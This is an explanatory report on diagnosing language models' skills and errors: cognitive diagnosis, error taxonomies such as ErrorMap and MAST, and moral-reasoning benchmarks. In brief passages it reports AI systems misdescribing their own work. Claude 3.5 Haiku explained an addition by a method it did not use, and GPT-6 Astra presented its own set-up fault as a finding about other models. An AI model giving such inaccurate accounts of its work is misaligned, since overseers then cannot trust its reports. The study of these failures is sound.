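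Both problems matter in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026), which applies DINA to 2,765 language models and 28 mathematical skills. The paper relies on a theorem about when the Q-matrix and the profiles can both be recovered. Among other things, the theorem requires, for each skill, a minimum share of questions that need only that skill, and some solvers with each possible combination of skills. But 28 skills allow 2^28 combinations, or about 268 million, so 2,765 models can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the profiles are right, though they could be, because its conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

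Liu and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew each solver's true skill profile. In the setting most like their real data, with 30 skills, 1,000 questions, 3,000 solvers, and slip and guess rates of 0.3, the method classified about 98% of individual skills correctly, but it got all 30 skills right for only about 61% of solvers. The simulated answers came from DINA itself, so language models, which may not behave as DINA assumes, would probably be harder to diagnose.

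### Four studies of language models

The earliest of the four large applications is FinCDM (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *From Scores to Skills*), which diagnoses knowledge of Chinese accounting and finance. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers mathematics, then extends its method to physics, chemistry and computer science. Liu and colleagues used the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Arda and colleagues' system, SkillEval, combines MATH with four other benchmarks.

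The table gives results as AUC where possible. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Study | Data | Skills and source of the Q-matrix | Baselines | Predictive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 models, 210 questions | 70 concepts, which experts assigned | Two other diagnostic models | Fit to the same answers only: AUC 0.99, against 0.83 for the better baseline |
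| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 models, 903 questions | 28 skills, from clusters of similar questions and solutions, adjusted to fit the models' answers | None | Fit only: average skill ranks models almost as accuracy does (correlation 0.96) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41 models, three mathematics benchmarks | 35 abilities, which a language model assigned and experts spot-checked | Overall accuracy, a single ability score, random numbers | Unseen questions: AUC 0.77 to 0.89, against about 0.5 |
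| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 models, 9,523 questions | 100 skills, from clusters of labels that GPT-4o-mini wrote | A single ability score, and a network with unlabelled abilities | Unseen questions: AUC 0.72, against 0.75 for the network |

FinCDM has the most carefully built Q-matrix. Three people with training in finance wrote and checked three questions for each concept, and they agreed closely about which concepts each question tested. Kuang and colleagues use the results to argue that equal scores hide different knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao 1.5 Pro both got 84%, but Gemini was stronger on leases and contingencies, while Doubao was stronger on long-term investment and financing decisions.

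Three questions per concept are very few for judging mastery. A model with the same 84% chance of answering every question correctly would still miss at least two of the three on about 7% of concepts, so its profile would show roughly five weak spots among the 70 by chance alone. Some of the mastery figures are also hard to believe. GLM4 got 63% of the questions right and Doubao got 84%, yet by the study's estimate GLM4 had mastered 40 concepts and Doubao 34. If mastering a concept meant getting all three of its questions right, GLM4 would have had to miss about 78 of the 90 questions on the other 30 concepts. Mastery is a statistical estimate and needn't match the raw answers so exactly, which makes it important to check the estimates against new answers.

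Kuang and colleagues' main comparison tested their method on the same answers they had used to estimate the skill profiles. The method reproduced 94% of those answers, but a flexible enough method can always do that. They also checked two concepts on which Claude 3.5 had failed, and five auditing experts mostly agreed about what the questions tested. But Claude had missed all six of those questions, so counting its wrong answers would have found the same weakness.

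### Do profiles predict better than one score?

The obvious rival to a profile is a single ability score. In item response theory, the standard statistical approach to exams, the probability that a solver gets a question right is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the solver's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a, its discrimination, is how sharply the question separates strong solvers from weak ones. A solver whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. With a at 1, a solver one unit better has a 73% chance. If this formula predicts a model's answers as well as a list of 35 or 100 skills does, the list adds little.

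Zhang and colleagues report a large advantage for skill profiles over a single ability score on unseen questions. But they gave every unseen question the same difficulty, so the single score gave a model the same predicted chance on every question, which forces its AUC to be 0.5. Their own method could use the skill labels, which carry information about difficulty. If all models do worse on calculus than on arithmetic, the labels will help predict which questions a model misses, even if no model has a distinctive profile.

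SkillEval found the opposite. On questions that other models had already answered, the single ability score reached an AUC of 0.86 and the skill profiles reached 0.82. This comparison isn't quite fair to the profiles, because the single-score method could estimate each question's difficulty from thousands of answers, while SkillEval had to estimate it from the question's wording. Using the wording allows SkillEval to handle new questions. A fair test would give the single-score method the same wording-based estimates, but neither comparison does that.

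In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) used medical exam questions to score the ability of 71 models separately on each of 11 topics. These scores correctly predicted 83.3% of held-out answers. But they did not report how well a single score for all of medicine would have predicted those answers, so the figure doesn't show whether scoring topics separately improved the predictions.

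The most informative result on this question comes from an appendix to SkillEval, in which Arda and colleagues predicted which test questions each of 200 models would get right. None of these models had been used to build the system. When every model was given the same profile, the average of the models already in the system, the predictions had an AUC of 0.68. When each model's profile was instead estimated from its answers to 7,618 other questions, the AUC rose only to 0.69. As far as this method could detect, the questions a model missed depended mainly on how hard they were for models in general, and hardly at all on that model's own strengths and weaknesses.

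The individual profiles did help to predict each model's overall score on each benchmark. The average error fell from 9.5 percentage points with the shared starting profile to 4.2 with all the answers. Twenty questions, each chosen based on the answers so far, reduced it to 6.1, about the same as 100 random questions. With 500 random questions, though, the profiles gave an error of 4.9 points, compared with 5.2 from simply counting right answers.

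Arda and colleagues also used profiles to choose a model for each question. The chosen models got 65.7% right, while the strongest single model got 61.6% on the same questions. The gain suggests that models have different strengths, but much of it came from differences between whole benchmarks. The model with the highest single ability score got 61.1% overall, but it got 53% on MATH, where the strongest model overall got 37.5%. Using the better of these two models for each of the five benchmarks would have given 64.1%. This accounts for over half of the gain without using skill profiles, although choosing the models this way benefits from hindsight.

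Profiles also transferred poorly to unfamiliar kinds of question. When Arda and colleagues left two benchmarks out of training, the AUC on them was 0.47. On one, a test of following detailed instructions, the models SkillEval chose did slightly worse than randomly chosen ones. Some of the skills that test required had not appeared in the training questions.

### Do human skill labels fit language models?

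A poor Q-matrix could explain some of these weak results. Three engineers checked 780 of SkillEval's pairings of skills and questions, and judged that the question did need the skill in 84% of them. They were not asked to look for skills that were missing from the list. Some of the groups are also odd. Neither of the two sample questions that Arda and colleagues give for "quadratic formula" needs the formula. One asks for the domain of a nested square root, and the other asks for the greatest value of (a + b)/a.

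The labels also depended on what GPT-4o-mini was shown. When it labelled the same questions twice, the wording of the two sets of labels overlapped by 73%. When it saw the worked solution the second time, the overlap was 37%. Another model, acting as a judge, preferred the labels made with and without the solution about equally often. So there may be several reasonable ways to divide the same questions into skills, and the quality of the predictions gives little help in choosing between them, since the AUC stayed at about 0.72 whether Arda and colleagues used 50 skills or 500.

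The skill estimates did contain some information that overall accuracy does not. Among models with the same overall accuracy, those with a higher estimate for a skill tended to do better on new questions that needed it, with an average correlation of 0.35. Part of this correlation came from differences between benchmarks, because randomly reassigning the skills within each benchmark still gave 0.22. The correlation was 0.14 after controlling for each model's accuracy on all five benchmarks. It was only 0.02 after controlling for accuracy on the benchmarks' 38 subsections, so the 100 skill estimates added almost no information to those 38 scores.

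Zhang and colleagues also support their labels by comparing how models rank on each ability across their three benchmarks. For 14 of the 19 abilities with enough questions in all three, the rankings were at least moderately similar. This could be because the labels pick out real abilities, but it would also happen if some models were just better at mathematics than others, since a strong model would rank high on every ability in every benchmark. The evidence would be more persuasive if the ranking for an ability in one benchmark matched the ranking for the same ability in another benchmark more closely than it matched the rankings for other abilities.

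In medicine, Luo and colleagues checked whether the questions in each topic measured a single ability, and dropped those that didn't correlate with the rest. They kept 645 of 1,100 questions, including only 31 of the 100 on communication skills. Models that did well on some of those 100 did not reliably do well on the others, even though an examiner would group them all under one heading. With 71 models, the correlations between questions are rough estimates, so they probably dropped some good questions too. Kimi K2, which ranked 12th overall, beat GPT-5 by nearly a full unit of ability in communication, but this result is harder to interpret because it depends on the 31 remaining questions.

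The Q-matrix of Liu and colleagues relies less on human categories, because the method can change a label that doesn't fit the models' answers. For example, a problem about finding the shortest distance from the origin to a curve was originally labeled "range of functions", and the method added "solve equations", which the solution does require. Even after such corrections, models that supposedly had every required skill got the questions right only 53% of the time on average, a slip of about 0.47. The slip was larger for harder questions. Either models with the right skills fail about half the time, or the 28 skills leave out much of what makes these problems hard.

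A slip that large makes wrong answers poor evidence of a missing skill. In the fractions example, one wrong answer divides the odds that a solver has the required skills by eight (0.1 / 0.8). With a slip of 0.47 and the study's average guess of 0.15, a wrong answer divides the odds by only about 1.8 (0.47 / 0.85). A right answer is more informative, since it multiplies the odds by about 3.5 (0.53 / 0.15).

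Most diagnostic methods also assume that gaining a skill never makes a right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues list this among the field's basic assumptions, and both Zhang's and Arda's systems enforce it. But children who begin to consider distance on the balance scale do worse on some items, so such a method could wrongly show that they had lost a skill.

### Missing easy questions and passing hard ones

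Sometimes a solver's answers fit no plausible level of ability. Suppose a solver's chances of answering five questions correctly, from easiest to hardest, are 90%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 10%. The probability of getting only the two easiest right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.26. The probability of getting only the two hardest right is 0.0002. Both patterns give a score of two out of five, but the first is about 1,300 times as likely.

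Person-fit statistics measure how surprising a pattern like the second one is. Luo and colleagues used one called Zh, which compares the probability of a solver's answers with what is typical for solvers of the same ability. They flagged any value more than 1.96 standard deviations below the expected value, which should happen by chance about 2.5% of the time. In human exams, such a pattern may mean that a candidate copied the hard answers or was careless with the easy ones. A language model might produce it because a hard question was in its training text.

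In the medical results, models at every level of ability showed misfit, but weak models showed much more. In most of the flagged cases among weak models, the model had correctly answered at least three questions that fewer than 20% of the models got right. Luo and colleagues attribute this to brittle responses to question format, but they accept that the cause for any one model remains open.

Guessing would explain much of this more simply than hidden expertise. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, which is better than the models as a group did on those very hard questions, presumably because most models chose the same attractive wrong answer. A weak model that was guessing could therefore get several of them right, and its successes would look anomalous because its ability score was so low.

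The team also compared each model's accuracy across levels of difficulty. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell, as expected, from 73% on the easiest questions to 3% on the hardest. A version of CodeLlama got 10% of the easy questions right and 14% of the medium ones. Its overall accuracy was 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because it often failed to reply with a single letter, as required, which counted as an error. Its scores therefore reveal little about its medical knowledge.

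Luo and colleagues call a model "difficulty-insensitive" if its accuracy rises at any step from easier questions to harder ones. This definition is too loose, because it includes Llama 3.3 70B, whose accuracy rose by half a percentage point between the two easiest levels, and gpt-oss-20b, whose rise rounds to zero. Codex Mini's rise from 88.5% on the easiest questions to 98.1% on the next easiest is more interesting, because it was one of the best models in the study. To find out why it did worse on the easiest questions, someone would have to read those answers and repeat the questions with different wording.

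### Are language models independent test-takers?

Statistical methods for exams usually treat candidates as people who learned separately. But many models on public leaderboards were made by users who further trained or merged the same few base models, such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies share many wrong answers.

Related models provide less information than the same number of independent models. Suppose that 3,000 models belong to 30 families of 100, and that within a family their results on a question have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating how hard the question is on average, they would provide only about as much information as 59 independent models. The estimate would also depend on which families were popular. In the data of Liu and colleagues, models based on Llama 2 averaged 28.5%, while those based on the newer Llama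 3 averaged only 12.1%. This gap probably reflects which variants people had submitted more than differences between the base models, especially since the researchers had excluded models that scored below 5%.

Relationships between skills also vary between model families. Arda and colleagues found that 52 of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, but only 52 of the 167 that had mastered divisibility had mastered dice rolls. In children, this pattern might suggest that divisibility was a prerequisite for dice rolls. The researchers looked for such links separately in the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families, and any two families shared between 9% and 31% of the links found in either. Many of the links may therefore reflect how a particular family learned, or chance.

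Shared ancestry also makes prediction tests easier than they look. A held-out model may be closely related to several models used to build the system, in which case its answers are not really new. For example, a harder test would be to leave out every model built on Qwen, estimate the skills and difficulties from the rest, and see whether a few dozen answers from a Qwen model could predict its other mistakes.

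## Can errors be sorted reliably by cause?

A Q-matrix shows which skills a question requires, but not why a solver got it wrong. To find out, someone has to read the wrong answer. Researchers who do this usually sort the answers into a set of categories called an error taxonomy. A reliable taxonomy could show a developer whether a model needs more knowledge, better reasoning or just a clearer prompt.

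A mark of zero doesn't show why an answer failed. Suppose a test asks for the boiling point of ethanol in degrees Fahrenheit, which is 173. A model that answers 140 has probably multiplied the Celsius figure, 78, by 1.8 and forgotten to add 32. A model that answers 148 may have confused ethanol with methanol, which boils at about that temperature. An answer of "about 173 °F" may fail because the marking program accepts only a bare number, and an answer of 173 will fail if the answer key has a misprint. Even a careful reader can't tell why a model answered 78, because it may have overlooked the word "Fahrenheit" or may not have known how to convert.

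Some failures have little to do with ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses certain scientific questions under the company's protective policies. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, it scored 93% on the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond when the testing company Vals AI passed the questions it refused to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 56%. About 85% of the failures behind the lower score were therefore questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly.

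In other cases the error is in the test. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that models' scores rose after the research group Epoch AI corrected its own benchmark of advanced mathematics. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that of eight other benchmarks Epoch examined, one passed, three had flaws and four came with too little information to judge.

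### How ErrorMap sorts wrong answers

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, automated the sorting. Their system, ErrorMap, uses one language model, the judge, to analyse the failures of others. The judge receives the question, the failed answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. The process then has five steps:

1. The judge works out from the correct answers what a good answer needs, such as a particular formula or a series of deductions.
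2. It checks the failed answer against each requirement and quotes the relevant passage.
3. It picks out the first major error that led to the wrong answer, summarises it in a few sentences and gives it a short label.
4. A model groups the labels into at most 25 categories, which it revises as it reads further batches of labels.
5. It assigns each label to one category, then repeats the grouping within each category to make subcategories.

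Only the short label reaches step 4, so anything else the judge noticed doesn't affect the categories. The team chose the first major error because later steps are likely to go wrong after an early one does.

ErrorMap examines only failed answers. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues justify this by saying that success "necessarily proves competence", which is too strong. Some of o3's correct grids on ConceptARC came with a wrong or unintended rule, and a taxonomy built only from failures would omit them.

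The team also used ErrorMap to build ErrorAtlas, a fixed taxonomy for comparing models. They sampled about 10% of the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets, roughly 7,000 failures, and derived 17 categories from them. The table shows seven of these categories. Its last column covers MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, three hard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Category | What the model does | All datasets, % of errors | Hard benchmarks, % of errors |
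|---|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | Leaves out something the task requires | 15.6 | 8 |
| Specification misinterpretation | Misunderstands the task | 11.5 | 6 |
| Logical reasoning error | Draws a faulty inference | 9.1 | 35 |
| Incorrect identification | Mislabels an object or concept | 9.0 | 12 |
| Computation error | Gets a numerical or algebraic result wrong | 8.5 | 22 |
| Output formatting error | Breaks a rule about format | 7.7 | Under 1 |
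| Factual error | States something false | 5.7 | 3 |

The overall figures depend heavily on which datasets the team chose. Of the 35, 14 test whether a model can call software functions correctly and eight are medical. The percentages also seem to be averages over datasets, since 9.1% of 7,000 errors would be about 640 logical errors, but the three hard benchmarks alone produced 947. That would explain why another list in the paper ranks logical reasoning errors first. Which mistake is most common therefore depends on the datasets included and, it seems, on how the percentages are calculated.

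None of the 17 categories covers a faulty question or answer key. The judge may leave its diagnosis blank if it finds no error, but the prompts for building the taxonomy ask which skills the model "failed to demonstrate". On a benchmark with many bad questions, ErrorMap could easily count mistakes in the test as mistakes by the model.

### Is the first visible error the cause?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say that the correct answers help the judge compare outputs "rather than diagnose root causes". Their examples show that these two tasks can differ greatly.

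In one ErrorMap case, a model had to say how many regions nine planes create, and it answered 166 instead of 48. According to the judge, the model had used the formula for the largest number of regions that n planes can create, although these planes were not arranged that way. But that formula, (n³ + 5n + 6) / 6, gives 130 for nine planes, so the model must have made another mistake or used a different formula. ErrorMap filed the case under "computation error", even though applying a formula to planes it doesn't fit is a mistake about geometry, not arithmetic. This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that about 44% of errors on the hard benchmarks had little to do with reasoning, because half of those were computation errors.

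Another example is close to a short proof. The task was to solve a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001 in positive integers. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite tried 12, 11 and then 10 as the largest number, and found the solution 10, 10 and 1. The first real flaw is that it stopped searching there. This left a gap in the proof but did not affect the answer, because no other numbers work. The model failed because it gave only (1, 10, 10) as its final answer, although it had written out all three orders. The judge noticed both flaws and combined them under the label "Incomplete solution set".

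The two flaws have different implications. A model that lists all the solutions in its working but reports only one may just have a bad habit in writing final answers, while a model that treats one solution as enough has missed what the problem requires. Changing 2001 to 251 would help tell them apart, because 251 is the sum of the cubes of 6, 3 and 2 and also of 5, 5 and 1. A model that stops at the first success would find only one of these sets.

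The label "missing required element" usually describes a symptom rather than a cause. Asked "what does tasmar contain", GPT-4o named the drug's active ingredient, tolcapone, and described its use in Parkinson's disease. The reference answer also listed 13 inactive ingredients, so the judge recorded an omission. GPT-4o may have been unable to list them, or it may have left them out as unwanted detail, which would have been reasonable. Asking for the inactive ingredients directly could show which explanation is right.

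The judge can also misread the answer. DeepSeek-V3 was asked which later decision was best supported by the theme of Russia's repeated defeats in a speech by Stalin. It chose the launch of Sputnik, but the reference answer was the creation of the Warsaw Pact. The judge recorded that the model never mentioned the pact, although the model had considered it and rejected it as not directly tied to backwardness. The judge therefore mistook a misjudged option for an overlooked one, and these errors call for different remedies.

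Counting only first errors can also distort comparisons between models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared Gemini 1.5 Flash with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 4.8% higher on a set of five benchmarks. Pro made far fewer errors of computation and incomplete reasoning, so they suggest that it may be worth paying for when a task involves calculation, which seems sensible. Suppose, however, that 100 of a model's answers contain an arithmetic error, and 40 of those also contain a later logical error. ErrorMap would record 100 computation errors and no logical ones. If the next version calculated perfectly but reasoned no better, ErrorMap would record 40 logical errors, and the new version would seem worse at logic.

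This assumes that the written steps produced the answer, and they may not have. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by the school method, but it had used a different one. A better way to test whether the first error caused the wrong answer would be to correct it and have the model continue from there. If the answer is still wrong, that error was not the whole cause.

### Would another judge or a human reader agree?

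The main check on ErrorMap used a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which accepted 91% of the judge's analyses as correct explanations. This is an easy test to pass, because the second model only had to approve an explanation it was given, and models share many of their mistakes.

For the categories, the second model was given the assigned category and another chosen at random, and it picked the assigned one 92% of the time. This is even weaker evidence than it looks. If every assigned category were only the second best of the 17, the best one would be the random alternative one time in 16, so a perfect checker would still pick the assigned category about 94% of the time.

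In a more revealing test, the researchers reworded the judge's instructions and ran the same judge again on the same questions and failed answers. They then compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 75 pairs, the labels differed only in wording, scope or detail, but in the other 25 they named different errors. Some of those 25 pairs might still have ended up in the same category.

The team then rebuilt the whole taxonomy with a smaller Qwen model and half as many failures. The new version covered about half of the original categories, including eight of the ten most common. This shows that another model can arrive at many of the same categories, but not that it would assign a given failure to the same category.

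The closest comparison between ErrorMap and human readers uses MMLU-Pro, which classified GPT-4o's errors by hand. It attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation, 4% to misunderstanding the question and 10% to other causes. ErrorMap produced a similar distribution, but two labellers can have identical totals and still disagree about most individual errors. If both assigned these five categories at random in these proportions, they would agree on only about 30% of errors (0.39² + 0.35² + 0.12² + 0.04² + 0.10²).

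Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It has the same formula as error consistency, except that agreement means both labellers put an error in the same category. If they agreed on 75% of errors, κ would be (0.75 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.64. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues do not report such a figure for people, so we don't know how often human readers would assign ErrorMap's labels.

### A taxonomy with measured human agreement

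Cemri and colleagues did measure agreement for the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published in 2025, which classifies the failures of language-model agents working together. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that they developed it from 150 records of agents at work, with help from expert annotators, who agreed with a κ of 0.88. MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) gives examples from each group: an agent violates its assigned role, one agent ignores what another has told it, or nobody properly checks the result.

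If a fault is present in half of all cases, a κ of 0.88 means that two people agree on 94% of cases, compared with 50% if they guessed. That is very good, but experts don't always agree this closely. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had properly grounded what they told each other. A typical failure was stating a count without confirming it. The experts' κ, calculated with a version of the measure for more than two people, was 0.40, which would mean about 70% agreement if half of the cases had the fault.

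High agreement among labellers also doesn't prove that a category identifies a cause. Nearly everyone would agree that GPT-4o left out Tasmar's inactive ingredients, but they could all be wrong about why. Labellers may agree most on categories that describe what is visible in the output.

Agreement between people also does not show that a model can apply their categories reliably. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled all 1,642 records in MAST. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the official instructions with a different judge, gpt-5-mini, to conversations between small models. The judge found design failures in 88% of the conversations, coordination failures in 68% and checking failures in 59%, so on average it found failures from more than two of the three groups in each conversation. These labels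 may be accurate, but a label that applies to 88% of conversations does little to explain why a particular one went wrong.

Some failures don't fit any single category. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to classify three failures by groups of forecasting agents. Two fitted well, including one in which later agents relied on earlier evidence without checking it. The third, in which the agents drifted towards a middle estimate, matched no single type.

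Larger samples help find rare types of error but don't correct wrong labels. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that 50 failed records were enough to cover all the broad categories in a set of 3,211, but finding the rarest detailed labels required nearly the whole set. If the original labeller had misread the records, a sample of any size would contain the same mistakes.

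### Errors in research work

Open-ended work often has no single correct answer to grade against, so Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

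These descriptions are useful to anyone deciding whether to hand over a task, but each error they describe could have several causes. A model may keep its first attempt because it can't detect the faults, or because it stops once it has something to submit. Its preference for its own work over better work points to the first explanation. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* provides some evidence for the second. In two long research runs, the agents' reviews of their own work raised many of the problems that experts later found. The agents added caveats but continued with unpromising ideas, and they finished with over half of their budget for model use unspent.

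On research tasks, as on multiple-choice tests, a score alone reveals little about why a model failed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that agents trying to invent a training technique achieved at most 15% of the gains from a technique that people had designed. The agents could have had poor ideas, tested good ideas badly or given up on them too soon.

One error from an earlier round of Epoch's tests is easier to interpret. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then wrongly attributed these failures to the models' capabilities and presented them as a key finding. The low limit may have been a slip, but the conclusion bears directly on understanding, because an experimenter has to distinguish a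 result from a fault in the set-up.

To test that diagnosis, someone could change the fault, such as by corrupting some input files or interrupting the connection. If GPT-6 Astra again reported the missing answers as a finding, it would probably not be checking why runs fail. If it identified the fault as soon as someone asked about the empty runs, it would have the knowledge but not use it unprompted.

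The categories may need regular revision. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the types of error on simulated office projects shift as models improve, and that weaker models fail at basic execution. ErrorAtlas drew on failures by models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so its proportions of each error type may not hold for late-2026 models.

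### Changing the question to confirm a diagnosis

Errors of logic and misapplied concepts bear most directly on understanding in the working sense, because the solver has not responded to what makes an answer right. Formatting errors, refusals and bad answer keys have almost no bearing on it. To interpret most other errors, researchers need a follow-up problem that changes only the suspected cause.

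| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports the diagnosis | Bearing on understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Accept the answer in any form | The answer is right | None |
| Missing knowledge | Supply the missing fact | The answer becomes right | Little, if the model then uses the fact correctly |
| Miscalculation | Provide a calculator | The answer becomes right | Little |
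| Misreading | Reword the question without changing the problem | The answer becomes right | Some, if familiar wording caused the misreading |
| Omission | Ask for the missing part alone | The model supplies it | Depends on why the model left it out |
| Faulty reasoning | Change the numbers and setting but not the structure | The same error recurs, even with the facts and a calculator | Strong |
| Bad answer key | Have experts solve the question without seeing the key | They reach the model's answer | None |

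A right answer after the change is not enough to show that the original error came from missing knowledge, miscalculation or misreading. A model that gets the original question right 60% of the time would seem to confirm any of these diagnoses 60% of the time, even if the change had no effect. Researchers therefore need to repeat the original question as well as the altered one. They also need to test an unhelpful addition, since any extra text might alter the answer. Wu and Xiao included a control of this kind when they compared real definitions with explanations that the model had written without seeing the source.

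## What counts as an error when a moral question has no answer key?

Most ways of diagnosing an error depend on knowing the right answer, but thoughtful people may defend opposite answers to a moral dilemma. Suppose a student has agreed to go to the prom with a friend, and then a disabled classmate asks to take the friend's place. Two models that give opposite advice might both be reasoning well, or both be repeating advice from their training text.

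### The facsimile problem

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature by Julia Haas and colleagues in 2026, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance is giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence is giving them based on morally relevant considerations. Moral competence is therefore close to understanding in the working sense. This description of the roadmap follows UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, which drew on the philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper.

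Haas and colleagues call the main obstacle the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. That data probably includes the dilemmas ethicists commonly use and much commentary on them, so a sensible answer to a famous case is weak evidence of competence.

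The roadmap identifies two further difficulties. One is moral multidimensionality, meaning that a verdict can depend on many interacting considerations. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if it protects a surprise party. The other is pluralism, the variation in moral norms between cultures and areas of life.

Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests to expose models that only imitate moral reasoning. These tests use unfamiliar cases, such as one in which artificial insemination creates unusual family relationships. Researchers should also vary the details of each case. A model's judgment of a lie should be able to change if the lie protects a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

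This works well when everyone agrees on which details matter. In a contested case, the evaluator may have to settle part of the dispute before marking the answer. Researchers have therefore looked for standards that don't require agreement on the verdict.

### A rubric of considerations

The prom dilemma comes from *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral cases. The model advises a person in about 59% of them. In the rest, it must decide what to do itself, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

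For each case, an expert in moral philosophy wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and a second expert reviewed it. The criteria cover identifying relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, weighing considerations against each other, giving helpful guidance and avoiding harmful advice. Each has a weight, from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically detrimental. Meeting a positive criterion or avoiding a negative one earns points equal to the size of its weight, and the score is the share of possible points earned. If a case had only three criteria, weighted +3, +2 and −3, an answer that met the first, missed the second and avoided the third would score 6 out of 8, or 75%.

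The rubrics don't seem to favour particular verdicts. For 30 cases, two groups of experts wrote high-quality answers that argued for opposite conclusions, and the two sets of answers scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average. Answers that experts had deliberately written to be worse scored lower.

Chiu and colleagues mainly graded the thinking that models write out before answering. On average, the 14 models satisfied 53% of the criteria for identifying considerations, 48% for weighing them and 81% for avoiding harm. The last figure may make the models look better than they are, because an empty response would also contain no harmful recommendations.

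Some of the low scores may have come about because Chiu and colleagues graded the models' thinking. Developers of closed models often release only a summary of it, which can leave out considerations that the model took into account. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied only 27% to 34% of the criteria in each category other than harm. When a later study graded open answers instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75%, the highest of 13 models.

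Length also matters, because a longer text has more chances to meet each criterion. Chiu and colleagues therefore report a second score, adjusted to a standard length of 1,000 characters. A model that averages 60 with texts of 2,000 characters drops to 30, below one that averages 40 with texts of 1,000. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) object in the position paper *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* that this adjustment rewards brief answers that satisfy the rubric without showing much reasoning.

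They also point out that an answer can mention a consideration without using it. An answer to the prom dilemma could mention that the first friend would be hurt, then give advice that doesn't take this into account, and it might still get credit. Another answer could give advice that accounts for the friend's feelings without mentioning them, and lose the credit.

### Ignorance, selection or a faulty rubric

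An answer may omit a consideration because the model failed to identify it, because the model ranked other points above it, or because a good answer doesn't need it even though the rubric demands it. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, tried to separate these explanations by having models write rubrics, as the philosophers had. For 100 of the cases, another language model checked whether each human criterion made the same underlying point as something in the model's rubric. For each model, the table shows the share of the human rubrics, by weight, that its own rubrics covered, alongside the score of its open answers.

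| Model | Human rubric covered, % | Open-answer score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models could list most of the philosophers' points when asked, which is good evidence that ignorance was not the main reason they left many of them out of their answers. People also choose which points to raise when they give advice, and a friend who raised 23 separate considerations about the prom would not be much help.

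However, the small models' results make the high coverage less impressive. Mistral 7B covered slightly more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The considerations may be common knowledge that even small models pick up from text, or the judge may have accepted loose matches. A useful control would compare each human rubric with a model's rubric for an unrelated case. If coverage stayed high, many of the matches would be coming from general phrases about weighing interests and considering consequences.

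A model that only imitates moral reasoning could also list considerations well. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

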